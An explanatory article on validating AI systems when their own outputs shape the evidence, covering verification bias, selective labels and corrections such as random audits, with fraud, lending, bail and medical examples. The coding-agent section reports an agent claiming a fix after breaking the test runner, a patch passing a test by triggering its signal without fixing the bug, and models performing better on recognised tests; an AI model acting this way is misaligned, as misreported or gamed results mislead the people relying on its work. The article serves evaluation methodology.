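# Validating an AI's reliability when its own outputs shape the evidence

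## How an AI's outputs enter the evidence about it

Validating an AI means finding out how often it is right, and on what kinds of cases, before people rely on it. The usual evidence is a record of past cases that pairs each of the AI's answers with the answer somebody later recorded. This works well when the AI cannot affect the source of the later answers, but often it can. For example, a fraud detector picks which payments investigators look into, a hospital alarm changes the patient's treatment, and a coding assistant writes the tests for its own code.

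Suppose an AI screens 10,000 insurance claims, of which 500 are bad. It flags 400, and 360 of those are bad. The reviewers have time to check only the flagged claims, and they never make a mistake.

| | Truly bad | Truly good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Neither flagged nor reviewed | 140 | 9,460 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Reviewers see only the claims in the top row, which the AI flagged. They found that nine in ten of these flags were right, but nobody knows that the AI also missed 140 bad claims, which the company paid.

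Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome for a case. A label is the recorded answer, which may differ. If the company files every unreviewed claim as good, the 140 missed claims are labeled "good" although their ground truth is "bad". The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) instead uses "ground truth" for the recorded value, and notes that this value need not match the real world. Anyone who reads "accuracy against ground truth" in a vendor's report should find out which meaning the vendor intends.

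Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (here, bad), which is 360 of 400, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the AI flags, which is 360 of 500, or 72%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag, which is 9,460 of 9,500, or 99.6%. Computing sensitivity from the company's labels would give 360 of 360, or 100%.

A self-confirming record is a track record that would look good whether or not the AI is reliable, because the AI's outputs shaped it. How far a record should raise anyone's trust depends on how likely an unreliable AI would have been to produce the same one. The claims file is self-confirming about sensitivity. It would be identical if none of the 9,600 unflagged claims were bad, which would make true sensitivity 100%, or if all of them were, which would make it 3.6%. The file is not self-confirming about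 precision, because an AI that flagged claims at random would have hit only about 20 bad ones in 400, and the reviewers would have noticed. This evidence about precision lasts only as long as the reviewers judge for themselves.

Real gaps can be wider than 28%. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, a figure nobody could have calculated from the alerts alone.

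### The routes of influence

An AI's outputs can get into its record by six routes, and several may be open in the same system.

- The AI decides which outcomes anyone can see. A bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.
- The AI decides which cases get checked. Police discover crimes in the neighbourhoods where a prediction program sends them, an example from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Unlike the refused applicant's repayment, the crimes elsewhere did happen. Nobody went to look.
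- The AI changes the outcome. A sepsis alarm goes off, nurses start antibiotics early, and the patient stays well. The file now holds a false alarm where there may have been a rescue, so this route can make a good AI look bad.
- The AI influences the human checker. A teacher who sees a suggested mark of 14 out of 20 before reading the essay will probably land somewhere near 14.
- The AI supplies the grader. A company has a language model answer customers' emails and a second copy of the same model score the replies. A mistake that both copies make counts as a good reply.
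- The AI recognises the test, or runs it. Drivers slow down for a speed camera they can see, and a model that can tell an exam from real work may likewise do better in the exam. An agent that runs its own checks can also report a pass from a check that never touched the work.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) instead sorts similar effects by the part of the system that a decision alters: the person, the person's recorded features, the outcome, or the data behind the model. According to the paper, the last kind of loop does not occur if cases join the dataset independently of the decision.

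### Tracing one label back to its origin

The first task of any validation is to check that condition one case at a time. Somebody can record where each label came from, which totals and percentages don't show.

1. Pick one case that the AI marked positive and one that it marked negative.
2. For each, write down who or what entered the label, what they had in front of them, and why they were looking at this case at all.
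3. Go back a step at a time until you reach either the AI or something it could not affect, such as a cardholder's memory of what she bought.
4. At every step, leave the case as it was and change only the AI's answer. What would the record hold then?

If the label stays the same at every step back, the AI did not influence it. If the label changes, disappears, or comes from a different person applying a different standard, the AI influenced it at that step through one of the six routes. A changed label needs careful interpretation where the AI can change the outcome, because a different answer may produce a different ground truth, and both labels could be correct.

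### A fraud detector

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. A payment must pass the terminal's security checks and then a set of hand-written blocking rules. Scoring rules and a learned model rate the authorised payments for risk, and the riskiest few become alerts. Investigators phone the cardholders and label each of these payments "genuine" or "fraudulent".

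Suppose a model flags a payment made with a stolen card, and an investigator calls the cardholder and labels the payment "fraudulent" based on the answer. The cardholder's answer doesn't come from the model, but the investigator called only because of the model's alert. The investigator also had the model's risk score on the screen during the call, which could affect the label when the cardholder is unsure.

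Now suppose the model had given the same fraudulent payment a low score. Nobody calls the cardholder, so the label depends on whether they read their statement and dispute the charge. If no dispute arrives within some period, such as a month, the payment enters the training data as "genuine by default", and the next model trains on it as an example of honest spending.

When investigators find a compromised card, they usually check all its recent payments, including those the model passed. This reveals some fraud the model missed, but only on cards that had already come to the investigators' attention.

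Automatic blocking makes matters worse. In the set-up of *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), nobody ever verifies a payment that the model classifies as fraud, so false alarms go into the data as fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) makes the same point from the customer's side: a blocked payment cannot give rise to the complaint that would otherwise have supplied a label. Putting the two kinds of system together gives this:

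| What the system did | Label if truly fraud | Label if truly genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the payment automatically | Fraud | Fraud |
| Alerted an investigator | Fraud | Genuine |
| Let it pass | Fraud if the cardholder disputes it, otherwise genuine | Genuine |

When a fraud detector blocks a payment, the payment is labeled "fraud" whether or not it was, so a detector that blocks everything it suspects always has a recorded precision of 100%. One remedy is to ask the cardholder, whose answer comes from outside the model. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* notes that some recent systems text cardholders directly about the highest-risk payments.

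The sources disagree about whether the true labels of payments the system lets through eventually become known. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* assumes they do, since fraud will surface. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say the unlabelled payments include some frauds that the system missed and the cardholder ignored. A validator should assume that some frauds stay hidden unless there is evidence otherwise, because cardholders can easily overlook small charges on a long statement.

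### A coding agent that writes its own tests

In this example, an agent receives a task, writes the code and tests for it, runs the tests and reports that everything passes. The label is "pass", and we trace it backwards from that report.

A coding agent edits the same body of code that its checks run on, so its edits can also change how the checks work. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) studied 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks by two mid-sized open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. In one attempt, the agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed at startup, so neither of the two requested suites reached its tests. The agent still claimed a fix.

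Even when tests run, a patch can pass without fixing the behavior they are meant to check. Another of Gao's cases concerns Django, a web framework, where an output wrapper's flush command, which should push waiting text through to the screen, did nothing. Qwen's patch left that command dead and made every write flush instead. The patch passed the official test, which writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then checks whether a flush happened at any point. Gao traced the events and found that all of the flushes came from the writes. The patch failed when the earlier events were cleared and the flush command was called by itself, and it also crashed on a kind of output that had worked before. The agent had not written the test, but its patch still shaped the evidence by triggering the signal the test looked for. This is one patch for one bug, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how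 common it is.

The expected answers in an AI's tests can also come from the code being tested. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five language models had written and had the same models write tests for them. They kept only faults that at most half of the benchmark's own tests exposed. The models wrote some tests in a fresh session from the task description alone, and others in the conversation that already contained the faulty code, which is how people normally use a coding assistant. Tests from the fresh sessions caught about 25% of the faults, and tests from the continued ones about 14%. When the researchers showed a model both the code and the description, it did hardly better than with the code alone, which suggests that it relied on the code to decide what the program should do. If the agent had written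 different code, it would have written different tests, and the trace is meant to find this kind of dependence.

Discarding generated tests that fail on the current code can make this worse. Many pipelines do this because the test is assumed to be wrong, but sometimes the code is wrong. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) reports that the filter then removes the tests that would have exposed the defect.

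Writing the tests from the specification removes the influence of the code, but the tests may still be weak. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 applications, without the code, and counted how many planted faults their tests caught. Claude Opus 5 caught the most, at 55.5%, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. About 95% of these two agents' tests were valid, meaning that a correct program passes them. A large number of valid, passing tests is therefore little evidence of how many faults a suite would catch. Each planted fault breaks a single requirement and may not resemble the bugs in real projects. On the other hand, the specifications were far more detailed than ordinary documentation, which should have helped the agents.

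### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Random errors, such as mistyped labels or a month of unusually easy claims, average out as the sample grows. With 400 reviewed flags, the 90% precision in the claims example has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. If the company ran the same process on a million claims, it would have 40,000 reviewed flags, and the margin would shrink to 0.3 points. But the number of missed claims would grow from 140 to 14,000, and the company would still know of none of them. It would learn more about sensitivity from a random audit of a few hundred unflagged claims than from the additional 990,000 claims.

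The statistician Xiao-Li Meng put this into a formula in 2018, which Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, restates. The gap between a sample's average and the true average of the population is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity (how much it varies from case to case), and ρ is the correlation between having that quantity and getting into the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and closer the larger the population. In the claims example f is 0.04, σ is 0.218 and ρ is 0.80, since the whole point of a flag is to pick out bad claims. The error comes to 0.85: anyone who took the reviewed claims as typical would put the share of bad ones at 90% when it is 5%. At a million claims all three numbers are what they were, and so is the error.

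A far smaller ρ can also make a large sample much less informative. Chooi applied the formula to a survey of 60,000 people taken before the 2024 US presidential election. Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part in the survey, and the correlation averaged about −0.0044. Before any reweighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were no more informative than 19 people drawn at random, and the 85 in Vermont were equivalent to 12. Meng summarizes the problem as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The larger survey was also less accurate when vaccination was surveyed in India in 2021. An online survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, while a designed survey of 2,700 had an average error of 14%, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*.

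Having a coding agent write more tests helps less than one would hope. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, a prompt that made Claude Haiku 4.5 question its own test suite raised its output from 4,374 tests to 7,789. The larger set, written with the code in view, caught fewer faults than the smaller one, written from the description. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to whether they solved the task. Adding other models' tests helps a little. When Egashira and colleagues pooled the test suites of three models, the combined suite caught 59% of faults, compared with 54% for the best single model's suite.

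## When a decision prevents the outcome from being seen

A bank that refuses a loan cannot see whether the applicant would have repaid it. Outcomes that can be seen only for cases decided in a certain way are called selective labels. They also occur in courts, since a defendant held in jail cannot miss a court date. Further investigation does not help, because the missing outcome never happened. This distinguishes selective labels from verification bias, which the next section covers.

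Let Z = 1 if the decider accepts a case (grants the loan, releases the defendant) and Z = 0 if not. Let Y* be the outcome the case would have if accepted; for a loan, 1 is a default and 0 is repayment. The recorded outcome Y equals Y* when Z = 1 and is missing when Z = 0. Some files store the product Z × Y* instead, which gives refused applicants the same 0 as applicants who repaid, so a validator should find out what the zeros mean before calculating anything.

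A lender can see its mistake when a borrower defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* notes that this imbalance may push decision-makers to be harsher than they should be. A bank that tightens its AI's cutoff after every default is under the same pressure.

### Letting accepted cases stand in for refused ones

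The simplest repair uses accepted cases to represent similar refused ones. Let X be everything on file about a case. If the bank approves half of the applicants with a certain X, each approved applicant counts twice, once for herself and once for a refused applicant like her. In general each accepted case gets the weight

weight = 1 / P(Z = 1 | X)

which is the inverse of its chance of acceptance.

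This works only if, among people with the same X, acceptance is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose 100 applicants have identical forms. A loan officer phones their employers, refuses the 50 whose jobs sound shaky, and writes none of this down. Of the 50 she approves, 5 default, and weighting doubles that to an estimate of 10 for all 100. If 20 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the true number is 25. No weights based on the forms can recover that number, because the forms are identical. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses U for what the decider knew that is missing from the file. A correct adjustment needs both X and U, and the validator has only X.

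If an AI makes every decision from recorded inputs, no unrecorded factor (U) affects its decisions. But an AI with a fixed cutoff accepts everyone on one side of it and nobody on the other, so no accepted cases resemble the refused ones and can be weighted to represent them. Human rules can create the same gap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to people who are ineligible.

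De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest trusting experts on the kinds of cases they almost always reject, and using the rejection as the label. They tested this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The method did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because there were few calls that staff confidently dismissed. In a partly simulated version with many such calls, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on them, and this did not show in its scores on cases with observed outcomes.

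Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests later versions of the method in simulations that vary the experts' shared bias, and reports that the method did best except in one failure mode. The method makes no sense when an AI made the refusals, because an AI with a fixed cutoff always makes the same decision on the same case.

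Other ways of filling the gap make their own assumptions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of handling the missing outcomes of jailed defendants in Pennsylvania data. One labels all of these defendants as people who would have missed court, which assumes that judges never jailed anyone needlessly. If an AI had made those decisions, this method would mark all its denials of bail as correct. Another method treats all jailed defendants as having appeared. A third reweights the released defendants, and a fourth gives each jailed defendant the outcome of the most similar released one. Both of these depend on the file containing all the relevant information.

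Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed, and those decisions rest on the same kind of forecast a model would make. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts annotate the missing outcomes. Their annotations are opinions, so scoring an AI against them measures how closely it agrees with experts.

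### How hidden information can reverse a ranking

Hidden information can also reverse a model's ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows this for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but others may not show at all. Confirming the diagnosis requires catheterization, an invasive test, and doctors choose whom to test partly from symptoms and blood results that are not available to an ECG model.

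In a hypothetical example, doctors test most patients with abnormal ECGs. They test few with normal ECGs, but those few include nearly everyone in that group whose symptoms point to disease.

| ECG | Patients | Diseased | Tested | Diseased among tested | Diseased among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 50 | 95 | 45 of 95 (47%) | 5 of 905 (0.6%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 350 | 900 | 315 of 900 (35%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

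A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means higher risk, which is true for those patients but badly wrong for the untested ones.

The same thing appears to happen with real patients. Schubert and his co-authors trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterization, to predict who would need a stent or bypass. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients. Patients who were not catheterized lack a diagnosis from the procedure, so the researchers checked the models' predictions for them against major cardiac events within 30 days. The AUC for these patients was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

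These events are an imperfect substitute, since a missed blockage may not cause one and they can have other causes. But the change of outcome cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained models on patients in Chongqing, China, and applied them to the same untested patients. Models trained to detect three kinds of heart attack reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709, so the ECGs contained information about the events. A model trained on unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% later had events, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

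In the researchers' simulation, the reversal persisted when the weights were based on the ECG alone. It disappeared when the weights used the true chance of testing, which also reflected information only doctors had, but a validator rarely knows that chance. The researchers instead recommend predicting something that the model's inputs can reveal, and testing the model on people other than those doctors chose to test.

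### Calculating what the missing outcomes could be

A validator who does not know what the decider knew can still calculate the lowest and highest possible outcome rates without assuming anything about the unseen cases. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 600, and 60 of those borrowers default. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If all of them would have, it is 460 in 1,000, or 46%.

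The range is also too wide to be much use, and narrowing it requires an assumption about the refused applicants. The approved borrowers defaulted at a rate of 10%. If refused applicants would default at one to three times that rate, they would add between 40 and 120 defaults, and the overall rate would be between 10% and 18%. Nothing in the bank's file supports the figure of three, so the validator has to justify it with evidence from elsewhere.

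If the bank's AI made these decisions, the same assumptions determine how good it looks. A refusal counts as a flag here.

| Assumed default rate among refused | Default rate overall | Precision of refusals | Sensitivity to would-be defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 67% |
| 100% | 46% | 100% | 87% |

In the 10% row, the AI does no better than refusing 40% of applicants at random. The bank's record is the same in every row, so the bank can't use it to tell whether the refusals were any good.

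Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. For each X, the analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on

P(Y* = 1 | Z = 0, X) − P(Y* = 1 | Z = 1, X)

which is the difference in default rates between refused and accepted applicants who look alike on file. Setting both limits to zero brings back the assumption behind reweighting. Wider limits give a range for each accuracy measure. The limits can come from a related outcome that is visible for everyone, such as defaults on other credit products, or from comparing deciders.

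They applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden information would suggest that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They report a breakdown level, the amount of hidden difference at which this gap disappears, so readers can judge whether so large a difference is plausible. In the example above, the breakdown level for the claim that fewer than 15% of all applicants would default is a default rate of 22.5% among refused applicants, or 2.25 times the rate for approved applicants.

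Regulators often need to know whether some other algorithm would be just as accurate and less discriminatory. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) addresses this question by studying the frontier, which is the set of algorithms that no other algorithm beats. One algorithm beats another if it does at least as well on each group's error rate and on the gap between groups, and better on at least one of these.

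Missing outcomes make both the current algorithm's position and the frontier uncertain, so a fair comparison has to use the same guess about those outcomes for both. If fairness means accepting the same share of each group, it can be measured without the missing outcomes. The paper's method can then test whether any guess puts the current algorithm on the frontier, without assumptions about how selection worked. If none does, the method can produce a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. For other measures of fairness, the method locates the frontier exactly by assuming that X captures everything relevant to selection, an assumption reweighting also requires. The paper does not yet apply the method to real data.

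### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

Different people may decide the same case differently, and this can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 60 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 104 default. Anywhere from none to all of the rejected applicants would have defaulted if approved, so the overall default rate is between 6% and 46% for the strict officer's group and between 10.4% and 30.4% for the lenient officer's. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences, so the narrower range holds for both.

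The lenient officer approved 200 more applicants and saw 44 more defaults, which suggests that 22% of borderline applicants default. This assumes that she would approve everyone the strict officer would. Rambachan and colleagues consider such an assumption particularly unlikely to hold for randomly assigned deciders. For example, one officer may be tough on existing debts and the other on short job histories.

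Chen and colleagues describe the conditions under which such a comparison gives the default rate for all applicants, including those both officers refuse. The officers must approve at different rates, and applicants must be assigned to them in a way that is unrelated to hidden risk. If one officer also offered easier repayment terms, that would make the comparison invalid, because the terms as well as her approval decisions would affect her borrowers' outcomes.

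A further condition is harder to meet. Among people with the same file, those whose approval depends on the officer must default at the same average rate as everyone else. If this held in the example, 22% would be the default rate for all applicants, so 58% of the 200 people the lenient officer refused would have defaulted. Chen and colleagues call their conditions for an exact answer overly strong, and derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail.

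That comparison isn't possible when a single AI applies a single cutoff. A bank that replaces its loan officers with such an AI therefore loses a source of evidence about its refusals.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, introduced a procedure called contraction, which compares a model with human deciders using only outcomes that somebody observed. It starts from the most lenient decider, who has the fewest missing outcomes, and makes that person's decisions stricter in the way the model recommends. For the two loan officers it works like this:

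1. Take all 1,000 cases of the lenient officer, who approved 800.
2. Choose an acceptance rate for the comparison, here the strict officer's 60%.
3. Have the model score the 800 approved cases, and sort them by risk.
4. Remove the riskiest 200, which leaves 600. The officer's own 200 refusals make up the rest of the 400 refusals needed.
5. Count the defaults among the remaining 600 and divide by 1,000.

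Suppose the count is 42. The failure rate is then 4.2%, compared with 6% for the strict officer at the same acceptance rate, so the model appears better.

The procedure requires random assignment and a lenient decider with many cases, and it cannot evaluate acceptance rates above that decider's own. It also counts the lenient decider's refusals as the model's. On its own, the model might have accepted 50 of the people the lenient officer refused, in place of the 50 riskiest of the remaining 600. If 36 of the other 550 defaulted, the model's true failure rate would be between 3.6% and 8.6%, depending on those 50 unseen outcomes. The model would still beat the strict officer only if fewer than 24 of the 50 defaulted. Rambachan and colleagues say the method returns a single point from the range consistent with the data.

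### The New York bail study

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to train a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could take the defendants whom lenient judges released, simulate jailing more of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and compare the results with those of stricter judges.

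The paper also simulates a policy in which the algorithm decides every case. This policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, but the paper also reports reductions in every category of crime it examined, including violent crime.

To achieve either gain, the algorithm would have to release some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The simulation assigned them the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. This assumes that judges learned nothing useful in the courtroom beyond what was in the file. If they did learn something useful, the jailed defendants were riskier than the released defendants they were matched with, and the true gains are smaller. Comparing lenient and strict judges avoids most of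 this problem, but it only shows what happens when the algorithm selects more defendants to jail in addition to those the lenient judges jailed.

There is other evidence that judges make mistakes. Rambachan (2022) developed a statistical test for whether a decision-maker's choices reflect systematic prediction errors, given assumptions about their preferences and information. He found such errors among at least 20% of New York City judges. This makes it more plausible that an algorithm could help, but does not confirm the size of the gains in the simulation.

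### Accepting some refused cases at random

A bank can also create some of the missing outcomes by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its AI refused. Suppose the AI approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and refuses 4,000, and 600 of those approved default. The bank then lends to a random 5% of the refused applicants, or 200 people, and 50 of them default. Weighting each of the 200 by 1/0.05 = 20 gives an estimate of 1,000 defaults among all 4,000 refused applicants. The estimated overall default rate is therefore 1,600 in 10,000, or 16%. The AI's estimated sensitivity, the share of defaulters it refuses, is 1,000 in 1,600, or 62.5%.

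Unrecorded information doesn't bias this estimate, because the bank draws the applicants at random. Every refused applicant also has a known chance of acceptance above zero, which a fixed cutoff doesn't provide. The remaining error comes from sampling. The default rate of 25% among the 200 has a margin of about 6 points either way, so the overall rate probably lies between 13.6% and 18.4%. With only 1,000 applicants, the bank would draw 20 people, and 5 defaults among them would be consistent with a default rate among refused applicants of anywhere from 9% to 49%. A small lender would need many months of draws to get a useful estimate.

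To keep this evidence reliable, the bank should record every draw and not let staff veto any, because a veto brings hidden information back in. Some applicants will turn down the loan, and the bank should report a range that allows for their missing outcomes. It may accept people near the cutoff more often than the riskiest ones, as long as it weights each person's outcome by the inverse of their chance of acceptance. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, since a single default by someone with a 1% chance of acceptance counts as 100 defaults. The result describes only the people who applied during the trial, and the AI's decisions may change who applies later.

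If the bank loses $5,000 on each default and earns $500 on each repaid loan, the 50 defaults cost $250,000 and the 150 repaid loans earn $75,000, so the trial loses $175,000. At those amounts, lending is profitable only when fewer than about 9% of borrowers default, so the AI was right to refuse this group as a whole. It may still have been wrong about the applicants just below the cutoff, where approving more applicants at random would cost the least.

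The ethical harm of accepting people at random depends on what acceptance involves. A borrower who defaults ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. A court that released defendants at random would put at risk people who never agreed to take part, and the law may forbid it for some charges. In the heart study, acceptance would mean an invasive procedure for patients whose doctors saw no need for one. Jailing people at random would be worse still and would serve no purpose, because the outcomes of released defendants are already visible.

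Leaving refusals untested also harms the people refused. In the lending example, an estimated 3,000 of the 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid. Where full randomization is unacceptable, a validator can ask for randomization only among cases close to the cutoff and report bounds for the rest.

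## When only the cases the AI flags are checked

Verification bias is the error in measured accuracy that arises when the AI's output affects which cases people check. The obvious remedy is to check some of the unflagged cases too. A reviewer who opens an unflagged insurance claim can find out whether it is good or bad, whereas with selective labels, a case such as a refused loan has no outcome to look up. It is hard, however, to choose the unflagged cases without bias and to check enough of them.

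### Which way the error goes

In the claims example, reviewers confirmed 360 of the AI's 400 flags, and nobody opened the other 9,600 claims, 140 of which were bad. The reviewed claims alone give a sensitivity of 100%, because they include none of the bad claims the AI missed. They also give a specificity of 0%, or 0 out of 40, because the only good claims among them were the false alarms. The true sensitivity is 72%, and the true specificity is 99.6%.

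Usually somebody checks a few unflagged cases, so the figures are less extreme, but they err in the same direction. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) explain in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that if positives are more likely to be checked than negatives, leaving out the unchecked cases overstates sensitivity and understates specificity.

If the company counts the unchecked claims as good instead of leaving them out, sensitivity is still 100%, but specificity becomes 9,600 out of 9,640, or 99.6%. This specificity is almost exactly right because nearly all unflagged claims are good. A plausible specificity therefore doesn't show that the sensitivity reported with it is correct.

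Precision is less affected. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it stays unbiased as long as the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. But if reviewers have time for only 200 of the 400 flags and pick the worst-looking ones, they will report a precision that is too high.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that remains the standard starting point. It takes the rate of bad cases among the checked ones and applies it to everyone with the same test result. Let F be the number of flagged cases and U the number of unflagged ones. Let p be the share of checked flagged cases that turn out bad, and m the share of checked unflagged cases that turn out bad. Then

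sensitivity = F × p / (F × p + U × m)

specificity = U × (1 − m) / (U × (1 − m) + F × (1 − p))

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Scans look abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 35 out of 60, or 58%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result, which gives about 67 cancers among all the abnormal scans and 50 among all the normal ones. Estimated sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, so the test appears to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms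 than the biopsied patients alone suggested.

The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the checked ones are as likely to be bad as the unchecked ones. In the scan example, this fails if the 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies because they had felt a lump. In the claims example, it fails if staff pull 600 unflagged claims that look odd to them. If 60 of those are bad, the formula applies a 10% rate to all 9,600 unflagged claims, which gives 960 missed claims and a sensitivity of 27%. That estimate is probably too low. If staff had picked short, simple claims instead, it would probably have been too high. We can't tell from the file whether the assumption holds, because that depends on the claims nobody checked.

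### A random audit of the unflagged claims

A random draw makes the assumption true by design. Suppose the company picks 600 of the 9,600 unflagged claims at random and its reviewers find that 9 of them, or 1.5%, are bad. At that rate, the 9,600 would include 144 missed claims, and sensitivity would be 360 out of 504, or 71%.

The audited claims need this weighting. An analyst who adds them unweighted to the file of reviewed claims gets a sensitivity of 98%, because the file then holds every flagged claim but only one in sixteen of the others.

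| Calculation | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims only | 100% | 0% |
| Flagged and audited claims, unweighted | 98% | 94% |
| Flagged and audited claims, corrected | 71% | 99.6% |
| Truth | 72% | 99.6% |

The 71% estimate is imprecise. Finding 9 in 600 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.7% to 2.8%, or between 66 and 272 missed claims. The 95% range for sensitivity is therefore roughly 57% to 85%, which is wide but excludes the 100% in the company's own file.

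A screening programme in Uganda ran an audit of this kind, with nurses in place of an AI. Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, studied about 11,200 schoolchildren whom nurses had screened for rheumatic heart disease with handheld ultrasound. All 522 children who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did a random 3,301 of those who screened negative. Among the scanned children, the nurses caught 98 cases and missed 24, a sensitivity of 80.3%. Correcting for the screen-negative children who were not scanned lowered sensitivity to 60.0%, with a range of 46.6% to 73.5%, and raised specificity from 89.0% to 96.3%.

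The audit also found that, of the 24 children the nurses missed, 20 had the earliest stage of the disease and none had an advanced stage, so the misses were less dangerous than the sensitivity alone would suggest. But the researchers could not correct the figures for each nurse separately, because the programme had not recorded which nurse had screened the children who had no follow-up scan. A company that audits an AI should therefore store the score, model version and cutoff for every unflagged case, even those it does not expect to review.

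Auditors need to apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged claims. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that checking positives more thoroughly than negatives inflates both sensitivity and specificity. If investigators interview the claimant in every flagged case but only skim the paperwork for the unflagged claims they audit, and the skim catches half of the bad claims, the company will estimate about 70 missed claims instead of 140 and put sensitivity at 84%. In the Ugandan study, the experts who read the full scans did not know the nurses' results. A company can similarly keep reviewers from knowing which claims the AI flagged by mixing flagged and unflagged claims before review.

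Auditors' false alarms distort the estimate even more, because good claims vastly outnumber bad ones among the unflagged claims. If auditors wrongly call 1% of good claims bad, they add about 6 false findings to the 9 real ones. The estimated number of missed claims then rises to 240, and estimated sensitivity drops to 60%. It is worth having a second person check every claim the auditors call bad.

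### Why rare misses need large audits

The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many missed cases the audit finds, and much less on how many claims it checks. Auditing 2,400 claims instead of 600 would find about 35 bad ones and narrow the range to roughly 65% to 79%.

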